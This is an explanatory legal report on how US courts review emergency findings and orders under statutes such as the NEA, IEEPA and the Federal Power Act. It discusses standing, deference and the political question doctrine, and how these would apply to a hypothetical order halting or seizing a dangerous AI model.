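# Judicial Review of Emergency Findings and What It Means for an AI Emergency

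## What is an emergency certification, and what does a court do when it reviews one?

An emergency certification is a formal finding by a legally authorised official that an emergency or a threat exists. It gives the government powers it lacks in ordinary times, such as freezing property, sending troops or keeping open a power station that its owner plans to close. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government act is lawful. When the act rests on a certification, judges must decide how much of the official's judgment to examine for themselves and how much to accept. The focus here is American law, with other countries included for comparison.

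The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, unlike the many constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency and suspend rights. Congress has granted these powers by statute, and most are available only after the president declares an emergency. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Elizabeth Goitein counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration of national emergency makes available. They range from military deployment to agriculture, and a few are drastic, such as the powers to take over communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. In Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, the Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko puts the number of emergency provisions at roughly 150, including some that don't need a presidential declaration.

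### From finding to order

Most national emergencies involve two statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) sets procedures but grants no emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) grants the economic powers that presidents most often want. *Partisan Emergencies* (Nathaniel Glass, 2025), a study of how courts treat contested declarations, counts 87 national emergencies over about 45 years, all but eight of which were used to impose sanctions under IEEPA or related laws. Under the two Acts, a White House concern becomes a binding order in four steps.

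1. The president makes a finding that meets the statutory trigger, the condition that Congress set for using the power. In the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the trigger is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". No agency has to investigate or make findings first, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out.
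2. The president declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. The president names the statutes that officials will use. Under the NEA, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018) chapter, nobody may exercise an emergency power until the president has done this. If the president names IEEPA, the government may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.
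4. The president or an agency issues an order that applies the power to particular people, companies or goods. Anyone who wilfully violates an IEEPA order risks up to 20 years in prison.

President George W. Bush's proclamation of September 14, 2001 shows how little writing the middle steps require. It opens with a one-sentence finding that a national emergency exists "by reason of the terrorist attacks" and the threat of more. The president then declares the emergency, backdates it to September 11, and lists six sections of military law and three of Coast Guard law. The proclamation includes no statement of evidence. It has a disclaimer near the end that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court.

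President Trump followed the same route in 2025, using IEEPA. He determined that an influx of illegal drugs had created a public health crisis, declared an emergency, invoked the Act and put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods. The challengers disputed the last of these steps, and the Supreme Court agreed with them in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, whatever the emergency.

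The government can use some emergency laws without a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act (NEA). Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Department of Energy can determine that an electricity emergency exists and order a power plant to run. Erika Kranz's *One year of Trump's “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court* (2026) describes the first such order of Trump's second term. On May 23, 2025, the department cited a shortage of electricity and ordered the operator of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep it open, eight days before it was due to close. The order ran for 90 days, and the department then renewed it. A presidential declaration would not be enough to support such an order. The Insurrection Act, which covers the domestic use of troops, and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which covers the detention and deportation of enemy nationals,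 can also be used without an NEA declaration.

### What Congress left open

Congress deliberately left "national emergency" undefined in the NEA. The House of Representatives passed a version that would have required the president to find a proclamation "essential" to the defence, safety or well-being of the country. A Senate committee removed that language as too broad and unclear, partly because it feared giving the president a new power to declare emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), the committee did not try to define when a declaration is proper. The Service's lawyer used dictionaries to define a national emergency as a sudden, unforeseen set of circumstances that endangers the nation and requires prompt action, but she doubted that a court could easily say whether a given situation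 fits.

Congress focused on how emergencies end. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on termination. The original Act let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such "legislative vetoes" are unconstitutional, and Congress then substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In practice, ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. President Trump vetoed the attempt to end the 2019 border-wall emergency. Glass records only one successful resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 and which President Biden was willing to sign.

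The yearly lapse has done little to limit emergencies either. There were 54 active emergencies in 2026, up from 30 in 2013, according to Chachko's *Notice & Comment* article. The oldest, President Carter's 1979 order blocking Iranian government property, is still listed as in force in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). Because Congress is mostly unable to stop a declaration, the courts matter more as a check, but the NEA also has no clause providing for judicial review.

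People can challenge executive acts under more general laws even when an emergency statute doesn't mention judicial review. Under IEEPA's one provision on the subject, if a court reviews a determination based on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge alone. Congress evidently expected some review to happen, but the provision states that it does not "confer or imply any right to judicial review".

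### What an AI emergency certification would be

US law has no category called an AI emergency. In this report, "AI emergency certification" means a finding that a particular AI model, a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or an AI-enabled attack poses a grave and urgent danger, followed by an order. The order might require a developer to halt the training run, disclose test results or disconnect a model from the internet, or allow officials to seize the model or the machines that hold it.

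No president appears to have made such a finding. Presidents do still declare emergencies on related subjects. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of August 26, for example, announced a national emergency to secure the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the electricity grid. Some emergency findings have involved AI, but not a dangerous model or an attack under way. In Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency under IEEPA over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, and restricted American investment in those technologies abroad. AI's demand for electricity has also been a factor. When the Department of Energy renewed the Campbell order in August 2025, it relied in part on a forecast of rapid growth in AI data centres, as Kranz notes.

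A president could try to use the NEA and IEEPA to act on a dangerous model, but IEEPA requires the threat to come wholly or substantially from abroad. If hackers abroad stole a model and used it to attack American hospitals, the threat would fit that requirement fairly well. The requirement would be hard to meet if a model misbehaved inside its American developer's own data centre, unless the government could identify a substantial foreign source for the threat.

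### Four questions for a court

A lawsuit over an emergency order can raise four questions: what the trigger words mean, whether the facts meet them, whether the law permits the measure the government took, and whether the people affected got a fair procedure. Judges are usually most willing to answer the questions about meaning and about the measure, and most reluctant to answer the one about facts.

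A court's willingness to interpret an emergency statute depends a good deal on whether Congress gave judges a standard to apply. Judges routinely interpret statutory terms, such as whether "invasion" can describe a criminal gang's activities or whether a threat has a "substantial" foreign source. The undefined term "national emergency" is harder for them. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), environmental groups and others argued that no emergency existed at the southern border and that defining the term was a plain matter of interpretation. The federal district court in Washington disagreed because Congress had given no guidance on how dire a situation must be. The court contrasted the term with "genocide", which is politically charged but has a settled legal definition.

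The same court was blunter about the facts. It said that whether the president was right that an emergency existed was "a quintessential political question", meaning one that courts leave to the elected branches, because any test it might devise would force it to make policy choices about security and immigration. It also observed that no earlier court had reviewed the merits of a declaration under the NEA. Glass finds the same avoidance elsewhere and thinks judges should instead treat "national emergency" as a statutory term like any other, especially when the parties disagree about whether there is a crisis. The court's worry about policy choices is legitimate, but its ruling is weak support for a general rule because it comes from a single trial court and the Supreme Court has never considered what the term means under the NEA.

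A judge can avoid deciding whether an emergency exists by asking whether the law permits the measure. The court can assume that the emergency is as bad as the president claims and still hold that the statute does not authorize tariffs or, as in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the cancellation of some $430 billion of student debt. When sixteen states challenged the border-wall declaration in California, the district court did not decide whether there was an emergency and instead examined the spending statutes on which the government relied.

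This works only where the statute invoked has limits of its own, and many have none. In *One Emergency After Another*, Ben Diamond (2026) reports that nearly 100 provisions have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself. That is around two thirds of the emergency powers, whether the total is 137 or 150. For example, the Defense Production Act, a law on directing private industry, waives the usual limits on federal investment in domestic industry as soon as a national emergency exists. If judges will not ask whether the emergency is real, and the statute sets no other meaningful condition, they may have very little to review. The scope of review in an AI emergency would therefore depend a good deal on which power the president chose.

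Courts can also avoid the facts by ruling only on whether the procedure was fair. In 2025 the government used the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Within weeks, the Supreme Court required notice and a chance to be heard before removal. When Chachko wrote for Notice & Comment, the Court had still not decided whether the Act, a wartime law, applied to a gang at all. An AI developer might likewise win the right to see and answer the allegations without getting a ruling on whether its model is dangerous.

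### How much deference

Deference is the weight a court gives to the executive's judgment instead of forming its own. It varies by degree, although lawyers often talk as if a court either defers or does not.

At one end, the judge decides the point as if nobody had decided it before. In the tariff case, for example, the government's argument depended on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", and the majority decided for itself what those words could mean.

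The court next considers whether the agency acted reasonably. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law for challenging federal agencies, it asks whether the action was "arbitrary and capricious", which depends on whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation that its record supports. A judge applying this test to the Campbell coal plant would ask whether the department had looked at the evidence on supply and demand and drawn a conclusion that a sensible agency could draw, not whether closing the plant would really have caused blackouts. Diamond wants courts to review findings more closely when an administration has a record of declaring dubious emergencies, for instance by holding evidentiary hearings and allowing wider access to government documents.

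A good-faith test is looser still. The judge accepts any honest assessment with some basis in fact, even one that most people would think wrong. An official can still fail this test. In 2025 a Trump-appointed judge blocked the federal takeover of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that the president's determination was "simply untethered to facts". Arguments about pretext, which claim that the stated reason for an act is not the real one, also belong under this test. An official may be right that a danger exists and still be using it to get something else.

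At one extreme, courts do not review the emergency finding at all. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the law provided no appeal from the president's judgment that the time had come to call out the militia. Nearly two centuries later, in the tariff litigation, the government similarly argued to the Supreme Court that the declaration of emergency was unreviewable. The Court decided the case on the meaning of "regulate" without reviewing the declaration.

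## Who can bring a challenge, and when will a court refuse to hear it?

Before a judge decides how much to defer to the government, the plaintiff must show the right kind of injury and a legal right to sue, and the judge must be satisfied that courts may answer the question. The government routinely contests these threshold points in emergency cases. When it wins on one of them, the judge usually does not rule on whether the emergency was real.

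### Who has suffered an injury?

Federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff needs "standing", which takes more than wanting the government to obey the law. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

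A declaration of emergency rarely injures anyone by itself. President Bush's proclamation of September 14, 2001 gave him powers over the armed forces, but no reservist had to report for duty until he signed a separate order that day calling up the reserves. Likewise, an IEEPA declaration usually does a company no harm until an order freezes its bank account or bans its imports. Plaintiffs therefore tend to sue over the order and argue that it is invalid because the underlying declaration is invalid.

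People can sue before an order takes effect, but only if the harm is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls under a surveillance law. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that the harm was "certainly impending".

Federal appeals courts disagreed about which plaintiffs could challenge the border-wall emergency of 2019. One in California accepted that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had standing because its members hiked and watched wildlife on land that the wall would spoil. El Paso County, Texas, argued that it would lose business and tax revenue because the government had taken money from a construction project at nearby Fort Bliss, but another appeals court found that loss too indirect. By the same reasoning, an AI developer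 could challenge an order to halt its training run, and a hospital that lost access to a model it used every day probably could too, but a scientist whose only complaint was that the government had exaggerated the danger could not.

### Who has a right to sue?

An injured plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a law or legal doctrine that entitles that person to sue. In July 2019 the Supreme Court let the government keep spending on the border wall while a challenge from California continued, partly because the plaintiffs probably had no cause of action to enforce the spending law in question.

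The APA provides the usual cause of action against a federal agency, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that it does not cover the president. In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted 922,819 military personnel stationed overseas as residents of their home states, which moved a seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington. Massachusetts won in the trial court, but the justices reversed. The APA allows review only of "final" agency action, and the commerce secretary's census report wasn't final because the president could still order changes to it. The president's own statement to Congress was final, but the president is not an "agency". The APA doesn't mention the president, and out of respect for the separation of powers the justices would not infer from that omission that Congress had agreed to review of the president's actions.

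Opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard met the same obstacle in the Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Under a 1990 law, the defence secretary proposed bases to close, an independent commission held hearings and made its own list, and the president accepted or rejected that list as a whole. The plaintiffs alleged that the commission had used improper criteria and held closed meetings with the Navy. Those claims failed under the APA because the commission's report was only a recommendation and the president made the final decision.

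An appeals court had let the shipyard case proceed by treating the president's approval of a flawed list as a constitutional violation, which courts can review even when a president commits it. Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected that approach, writing that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Otherwise, he wrote, the exception for constitutional claims would leave little of the rule. The 1990 law also let the president approve or reject the list for any reason, so it set no limit that a court could enforce.

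*Dalton* left open some statutory claims against presidents. Rehnquist assumed for the sake of argument that courts could hear some of them outside the APA. Justice Blackmun, in a concurrence, understood the ruling to leave room for ultra vires claims, which allege that an official acted beyond any legal authority. Plaintiffs normally bring such claims against the officials who carry out the president's order. In 1952, for example, the steel companies challenged President Truman's seizure of their mills by suing the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer.

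After *Dalton*, much depends on whether a statute gives the president a free choice or sets a condition. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal organisation that backed the government in the tariff litigation, argued that IEEPA gives a free choice. It relied on *Dalton* and on *United States v. George S. Bush & Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court refused to examine President Franklin Roosevelt's judgment that higher duties on some Japanese goods were necessary. Thirteen former officials took the opposite view in the *Brief of Former Senior Military, National Security, and Foreign Policy Government Officials* (2025). They pointed out that when Congress wants to leave a matter to the executive, it tends to write that an official may act "whenever" he "shall deem" it advisable. IEEPA instead lets the president use its powers only to deal with an unusual and extraordinary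 threat and not "for any other purpose".

The former officials have the better reading. The base-closure law in *Dalton* contained no condition, and the 1930 tariff law in *George S. Bush* made the president's own judgment the test. But the president's defenders have some textual support, because IEEPA's powers become available "if the President declares" an emergency over the threat.

### How narrow is an ultra vires claim?

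*Leedom v. Kyne* (1958) is the leading modern case on ultra vires claims against agencies. The National Labor Relations Board had put professional and other employees into one bargaining unit without the vote the statute required. Ordinary review was unavailable, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit because the Board had done something Congress had specifically forbidden.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court emphasised how rarely a claim that an agency acted ultra vires (beyond its legal powers) can succeed. The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state and Fasken, a local land and oil business, argued that the commission had no power to license storage away from a reactor site. By law, only a "party" to the licensing proceeding can sue over such a licence, and neither had become one. They argued that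 they could sue anyway because the licence was ultra vires. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three.

Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion limits ultra vires review to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its delegated powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. An arguable misreading of the law is not enough. The claim also fails if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has ruled out every other kind of review. Kavanaugh borrowed a lower court's description of the claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

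The ruling concerned an agency, but it may also affect challenges to presidential orders. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts expected it to limit ultra vires review more widely. The rule about alternative routes is less likely to block a challenge to a presidential order, because there is often no other route. The requirement of a specific prohibition could be a greater obstacle. A plaintiff under IEEPA could cite the words "for any other purpose", which look much like a prohibition, but would have much less to cite under a law whose only condition is that a national emergency exists.

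### When is an emergency a political question?

Even a plaintiff with standing and a cause of action loses if the case turns on a political question. The test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which Tennessee voters challenged legislative districts that the state had not redrawn since 1901. The Supreme Court let them sue and listed six signs that a question does not belong in court:

- The Constitution commits the issue to another branch.
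- Judges have no manageable standards for deciding it.
- They could not decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind that isn't theirs to make.
- A ruling would show disrespect for another branch.
- There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
- Conflicting statements from different branches would embarrass the country.

The first two matter most today. The district court in *Center for Biological Diversity* relied largely on the lack of standards when it refused to decide whether there was an emergency at the southern border.

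The former officials argue that IEEPA supplies the standards. Judges already interpret "unusual" when applying the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, and they routinely decide whether "extraordinary circumstances" exist. One court has read "unusual and compelling urgency" in a military purchasing law to mean an urgency of limited duration. The former officials also quote Kavanaugh, who wrote as an appeals judge in 2010 that the Supreme Court had never applied the political question doctrine to an alleged statutory violation.

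The American Center for Law and Justice argues that the same words show Congress left the matter to the president, since "unusual", "extraordinary" and "threat" all call for subjective assessment. It says that judges lack the secret intelligence and expertise to assess foreign dangers, and that such assessments involve "large elements of prophecy", a phrase from *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948). In that case the Supreme Court refused to review a president's decision on overseas air routes, even though he had acted under a statute. The Court did not formally apply the political question doctrine, but Waterman, a steamship company that had been denied a route, still got no review, so Kavanaugh's observation proves less than it seems to.

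Just Security's *A SCOTUS Bench Memo for the Trump Tariff Case* (2025) summarises another government argument from the tariff litigation, that only Congress can check an emergency finding because IEEPA requires the president only to report to Congress. The former officials think the reporting duty supports judicial review. The president must explain to Congress why the circumstances amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat, and they think Congress would not have asked for reasons if a bare assertion were enough. In addition, 31 former federal judges told the Court that it could and must review whether the president had met the conditions. The government's argument has been somewhat weaker since 1983, because Congress can now seldom end an emergency without a two-thirds vote.

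Secrecy and the difficulty of prediction are good reasons for a judge to defer on the facts, but weaker reasons for refusing to say what "unusual" means. Even the four appeals judges who would have upheld the tariffs would not call the threat requirement "wholly unreviewable". Review is harder to justify when the only disputed statutory term is "national emergency", which is undefined. As the former officials acknowledge, Congress relied on the individual emergency statutes to set the conditions.

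### What if Congress has barred review?

Courts presume that Congress wants executive action to be reviewable, but Congress can rebut the presumption by barring review in the statute. Under the Arms Export Control Act, for example, the president's designation of items as defence articles "shall not be subject to judicial review". IEEPA has no comparable bar, and its clause on classified evidence neither creates nor removes a right to review.

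The law on foreign investment explicitly bars courts from reviewing the president's actions under it or the findings behind them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The president may block a purchase after finding credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and concluding that other laws (IEEPA aside) are inadequate to deal with the danger.

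In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a company won a due process challenge despite the bar on judicial review. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, recounts that Ralls, which had Chinese owners, acquired four sites near an American military base. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) objected, and President Obama ordered the company to sell. The trial court held that it could not review the decision and that Ralls had received all the process it was due. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed, holding that the government had taken the company's property without due process because CFIUS had relied heavily on classified material and given Ralls very little chance to respond. The court required the government to disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer it, but did not question whether the sites posed a danger.

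The parties settled soon afterwards, so no court ruled on what a fairer process would have led to. Few rulings have followed. TikTok and Nippon Steel later challenged CFIUS decisions in court, but Evans notes that changes in government policy made both suits largely moot. *Ralls* therefore remains the main guide, although it is an appeals court decision about a company with property at stake in the United States. It is consistent with *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the director's discretion. The Court said that Congress would have to be very clear if it wanted to bar constitutional claims too.

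Congress can also channel review by limiting which court can hear a challenge, when it can be filed or who can bring it. The nuclear licensing law does all three, sending cases to an appeals court within 60 days and admitting only parties to the proceeding. Since 2018, the foreign-investment law has required challenges to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The procurement-security law that the Pentagon used against the AI company Anthropic in 2026 also has a channelling clause. In the tariff cases, the parties fought over which court should hear them. A plaintiff who picks the wrong court can lose weeks, which matters a lot if an order runs for only 90 days.

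### Why does it matter who makes the finding?

Because of *Franklin*, the same finding can face very different scrutiny depending on who signs it. If an agency head certifies a danger and issues an order, the people it affects can normally use the APA to demand the administrative record (the documents the agency had before it) and ask the court to set the order aside if the reasoning doesn't hold up. The exceptions are laws that bar review and decisions that Congress has left wholly to the agency's discretion. If the president signs, the plaintiff has to show a breach of the Constitution or of a clear statutory limit, and the APA doesn't require the president to give a reasoned explanation. In *Constraining the Statutory President*, the law professor Kathryn Kovacs stresses that presidents have this freedom even when all their authority comes from a statute.

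*Dalton* shows that when an agency investigates and the president decides, the APA may cover neither of them. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny of a weak technical case could have an agency write the analysis and the president sign the finding, if the statute gave the power to the president.

The government can't always avoid review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) by having the president act instead of an agency. The emergency power over electricity belongs to the Department of Energy, so the department had to make and defend its own findings about the Campbell coal plant. Many presidential orders also need an agency to write rules or issue licences before they take effect, and plaintiffs can often challenge those steps under the APA. Lower courts disagree about whether plaintiffs can do so when the agency is only exercising a power the president has delegated to it.

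### Can anyone force the government to find an emergency?

Some challengers complain that officials have ignored a danger. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups tried to force a finding that Japan was undermining international limits on whaling. Under American law, once the commerce secretary certified this, the government had to cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. The secretary had agreed not to certify in return for Japan's promise to stop commercial whaling by 1988. Two lower courts ordered the certification. The Supreme Court held that the case was not a political question, but ruled five to four that the law did not require the secretary to certify every breach of a quota.

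Workplace safety law is a closer parallel, because the labour secretary must issue an emergency standard after determining that workers face a "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary. In 1983 a trial judge gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration 20 days to issue one for ethylene oxide, a toxic gas used to sterilise medical equipment. The appeals court in Washington reversed that order because the judge had substituted his own view of the evidence for the agency's, but it told the agency to speed up work on an ordinary rule. In 2020 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked the same court to force an emergency standard for COVID-19. The court refused in a brief order, finding that the agency had reasonably decided a standard was not necessary at that time.

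Suits to force an official to act under an emergency law usually fail. A court can compel only a specific step that the law requires, as the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), and most emergency laws permit officials to act without requiring them to. The NEA, for example, merely authorises the president to declare an emergency. A suit to force a presidential declaration would almost certainly fail, because the president is outside the APA and courts have been very reluctant to give a president orders since *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). Plaintiffs may also lack standing, as Texas and Louisiana did in 2023 when the Supreme Court held that they could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

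A plaintiff has the best chance against an agency that has formally refused a request and given bad reasons. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not decline to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars for policy reasons unrelated to whether the gases endangered the public. The Court required the agency only to give reasons that the statute allowed, not to find a danger. The agency made that finding in December 2009, more than two and a half years later and under a new president.

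## How far did courts defer to emergency findings before 2025?

Lawyers can cite a long line of Supreme Court decisions for accepting an emergency finding and another for examining it, but the decisions conflict less than they seem to. Several of the government's victories depended on statutes that left the choice to an official or on security judgments that involved no declared emergency. In the government's most famous defeat, over the seizure of the steel mills in 1952, the justices did not question the danger.

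### Calling out the militia

*Martin v. Mott* arose from the War of 1812. In August 1814, at President Madison's request, the governor of New York ordered part of the state's militia into federal service. Jacob Mott, a private, did not report. A court martial later fined him $96, and when a deputy marshal named Martin took his goods to pay the fine, Mott sued to get them back. The 1795 militia law allowed the president to call out troops against an invasion or an imminent danger of one. One of Mott's nineteen objections was that Martin's pleadings never stated that the president had found that either existed.

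Justice Story answered that the president alone decides whether the danger exists, and that the decision binds everyone else. He reasoned that soldiers who stopped to weigh the evidence might give the enemy time to succeed, and that the evidence might fall short of legal proof or include state secrets. He added, as a rule of interpretation, that if a statute lets someone use a power "upon his own opinion of certain facts", that person is the only judge of those facts. If a president abused the power, he wrote, the remedy was frequent elections and a watchful Congress.

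The rule is broad, but the justices had nothing to investigate, because the country was openly at war and British troops burned Washington that same August. Story mainly feared that soldiers would decide for themselves whether to obey, which is different from a judge reviewing the order. But he also objected to letting a jury decide whether the danger was real, so the government's modern reading has some basis.

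A century later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) limited what an official could do with such a power. In August 1931, Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared several oil-producing counties to be in insurrection, saying that producers were defying the conservation laws and that angry citizens might take matters into their own hands. Troops shut the wells, which soon reopened under production limits set by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator. Some producers then won a temporary federal court order against the commission's limits. Sterling responded by having his general impose the same limit, 165 barrels per well per day, by military order, and he later cut it in stages to 100. According to Time's *Courts & Oil*, his actions and those of Oklahoma's governor drove the price of crude from 10 cents a barrel to more than $1.

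The trial court took evidence and found that there had been no riot and that the courts had stayed open. Only the general had obstructed them, by ignoring the order. Witnesses had heard rumours of dynamite, but nobody could identify a threat against any particular property.

Chief Justice Hughes, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, cited *Martin* and accepted that a governor's decision to call out troops is "conclusive". But he held that judges decide the "allowable limits of military discretion" and whether an official has overstepped them. The governor's lawyers suggested that courts might hold him to account after the emergency but could not stop him during it. Hughes rejected this argument and upheld the injunction.

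Formally, the Court reviewed the measure and left the declaration alone. In practice, it could not separate the two, because its conclusion that no military necessity justified the oil limits depended on the trial court's finding that nothing like an insurrection had occurred. Both sides could therefore draw on the decision when troop deployments came before the courts in 2025.

### Whether an emergency has ended

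The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) is the clearest authority for courts to ask whether an emergency exists. The First World War had filled Washington with government workers, and in 1919 Congress imposed rent control there for two years. Congress extended the law twice, declaring in May 1922 that the emergency still existed and would justify controls until May 1924. In August 1922, a rent commission cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house. The owners argued that the housing emergency was over and that without it the law violated their property rights under the Fifth Amendment.

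Justice Holmes wrote that judges owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts but may not ignore "an obvious mistake" when the law's validity depends on those facts. He considered a declaration about the future only a prophecy, which events may prove wrong. Holmes noted that the government now employed fewer people in Washington and that new building might have made homes easier to find. If the only question had been whether the rent law was still in force on the day of the ruling, the justices would have said it was not. But the rent order dated from 1922, so they sent the case back for a trial court to establish what conditions had been at the time.

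The declaration in *Chastleton* came from Congress, which makes the decision more striking, since courts usually defer to Congress at least as much as to the president. But the facts mattered only because the law's constitutionality depended on an emergency. In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the Court had relied on the wartime emergency to justify interfering with landlords' rights. Courts now uphold most economic regulation without requiring an emergency, so a business could seldom defeat a regulation today by showing that no emergency exists. That argument remains useful where a measure restricts a right that courts still protect closely, such as free speech.

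### Korematsu

Deference did the most harm in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In May 1942 the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave part of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen whose loyalty nobody questioned, stayed in San Leandro, California, and a federal court convicted him for it. He argued, among other things, that any danger of a Japanese invasion had passed by then.

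Justice Black began his majority opinion by stating that courts must apply "the most rigid scrutiny" to restrictions on a single racial group, but he did not apply it. He asked only whether the justices could reject the army's judgment as unfounded, and concluded that they could not. He dismissed the argument about invasion in a sentence. He also treated later events inconsistently. To confirm that some Japanese Americans were disloyal, he cited investigations made after the removal, in which about 5,000 refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States. But he declined to use "the calm perspective of hindsight" to find the army's actions unjustified. He cited *Chastleton* only to explain that the Court was upholding the order as of the time the army made it.

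Three justices dissented. Justice Murphy quoted *Sterling* on the limits of military discretion, examined the army's reasons and found that they rested largely on racial assumptions. His opinion shows that a judge could have tested the army's claim with the law and evidence then available. On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the Court ordered the release of a Japanese American woman who the government admitted was loyal, holding that the president's orders did not authorise her continued detention. Even in wartime, the justices were more willing to interpret the orders than to question the danger used to justify them.

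The government had also misled the Court. As Glass recounts, its brief relied heavily on a report by General John DeWitt containing statements about Japanese Americans' loyalty that the government knew were false. Some officials had argued among themselves over parts of the report, but the solicitor general defended it in sweeping terms when the justices asked about it. Justice Douglas, who voted with the majority, later regretted following the Pentagon "so literally".

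*Korematsu* lost its authority in stages. In 1983 a report commissioned by Congress, *Personal Justice Denied*, concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal of Japanese Americans and that the Court's decisions had been "overruled in the court of history". The same year a federal district judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence, but a district court could not overturn the Supreme Court's precedent. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice Roberts repeated the report's phrase and wrote that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided".

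Lawyers commonly treat *Korematsu* as overruled, but Roberts also said it had nothing to do with the case before him, so his remarks were technically unnecessary to the result. He condemned the forced relocation of citizens because of their race but did not say how much evidence a court should demand the next time the executive claims that a danger leaves it no choice. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s logic by accepting a discriminatory policy on a superficial claim of national security.

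### Security judgments without a declared emergency

*Trump v. Hawaii* is one of three modern decisions that the government often cites for deference, none of which reviewed a declaration of emergency. *Hawaii* concerned a 2017 proclamation that restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries, North Korea and Venezuela. Immigration law lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners "whenever" he "finds" that it would be detrimental to American interests. The challengers wanted a fuller finding and better evidence. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the statute left nearly everything to the president and that a twelve-page proclamation, based on a review by several agencies of other countries' vetting information, was more than enough.

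The challengers also argued that the real motive was hostility to Muslims, citing President Trump's campaign call for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The five-justice majority considered his statements but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to national security. The statutory ruling closely fits Story's rule in *Martin*, but it is weaker support for deference under a law that sets a condition, as IEEPA does.

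*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) began as a personnel dispute. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some convictions and his past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide only whether Congress had given the board the power to review the reasons for denying a clearance, and it held that Congress had not.

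Justice Blackmun's reasoning went further than this question required. He wrote that granting a clearance means predicting whether someone might compromise secrets, and that an "outside nonexpert body" cannot reasonably second-guess that prediction or decide what margin of error is acceptable. Government lawyers have quoted the passage ever since, but they rely less on his qualification that courts are reluctant to intervene in military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Egan also received some process, since the Navy had given him notice of its reasons and he had answered them.

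In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The State Department had designated both as terrorist organisations, and a federal law made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training. The challengers said that applying the law to peaceful advice violated the First Amendment.

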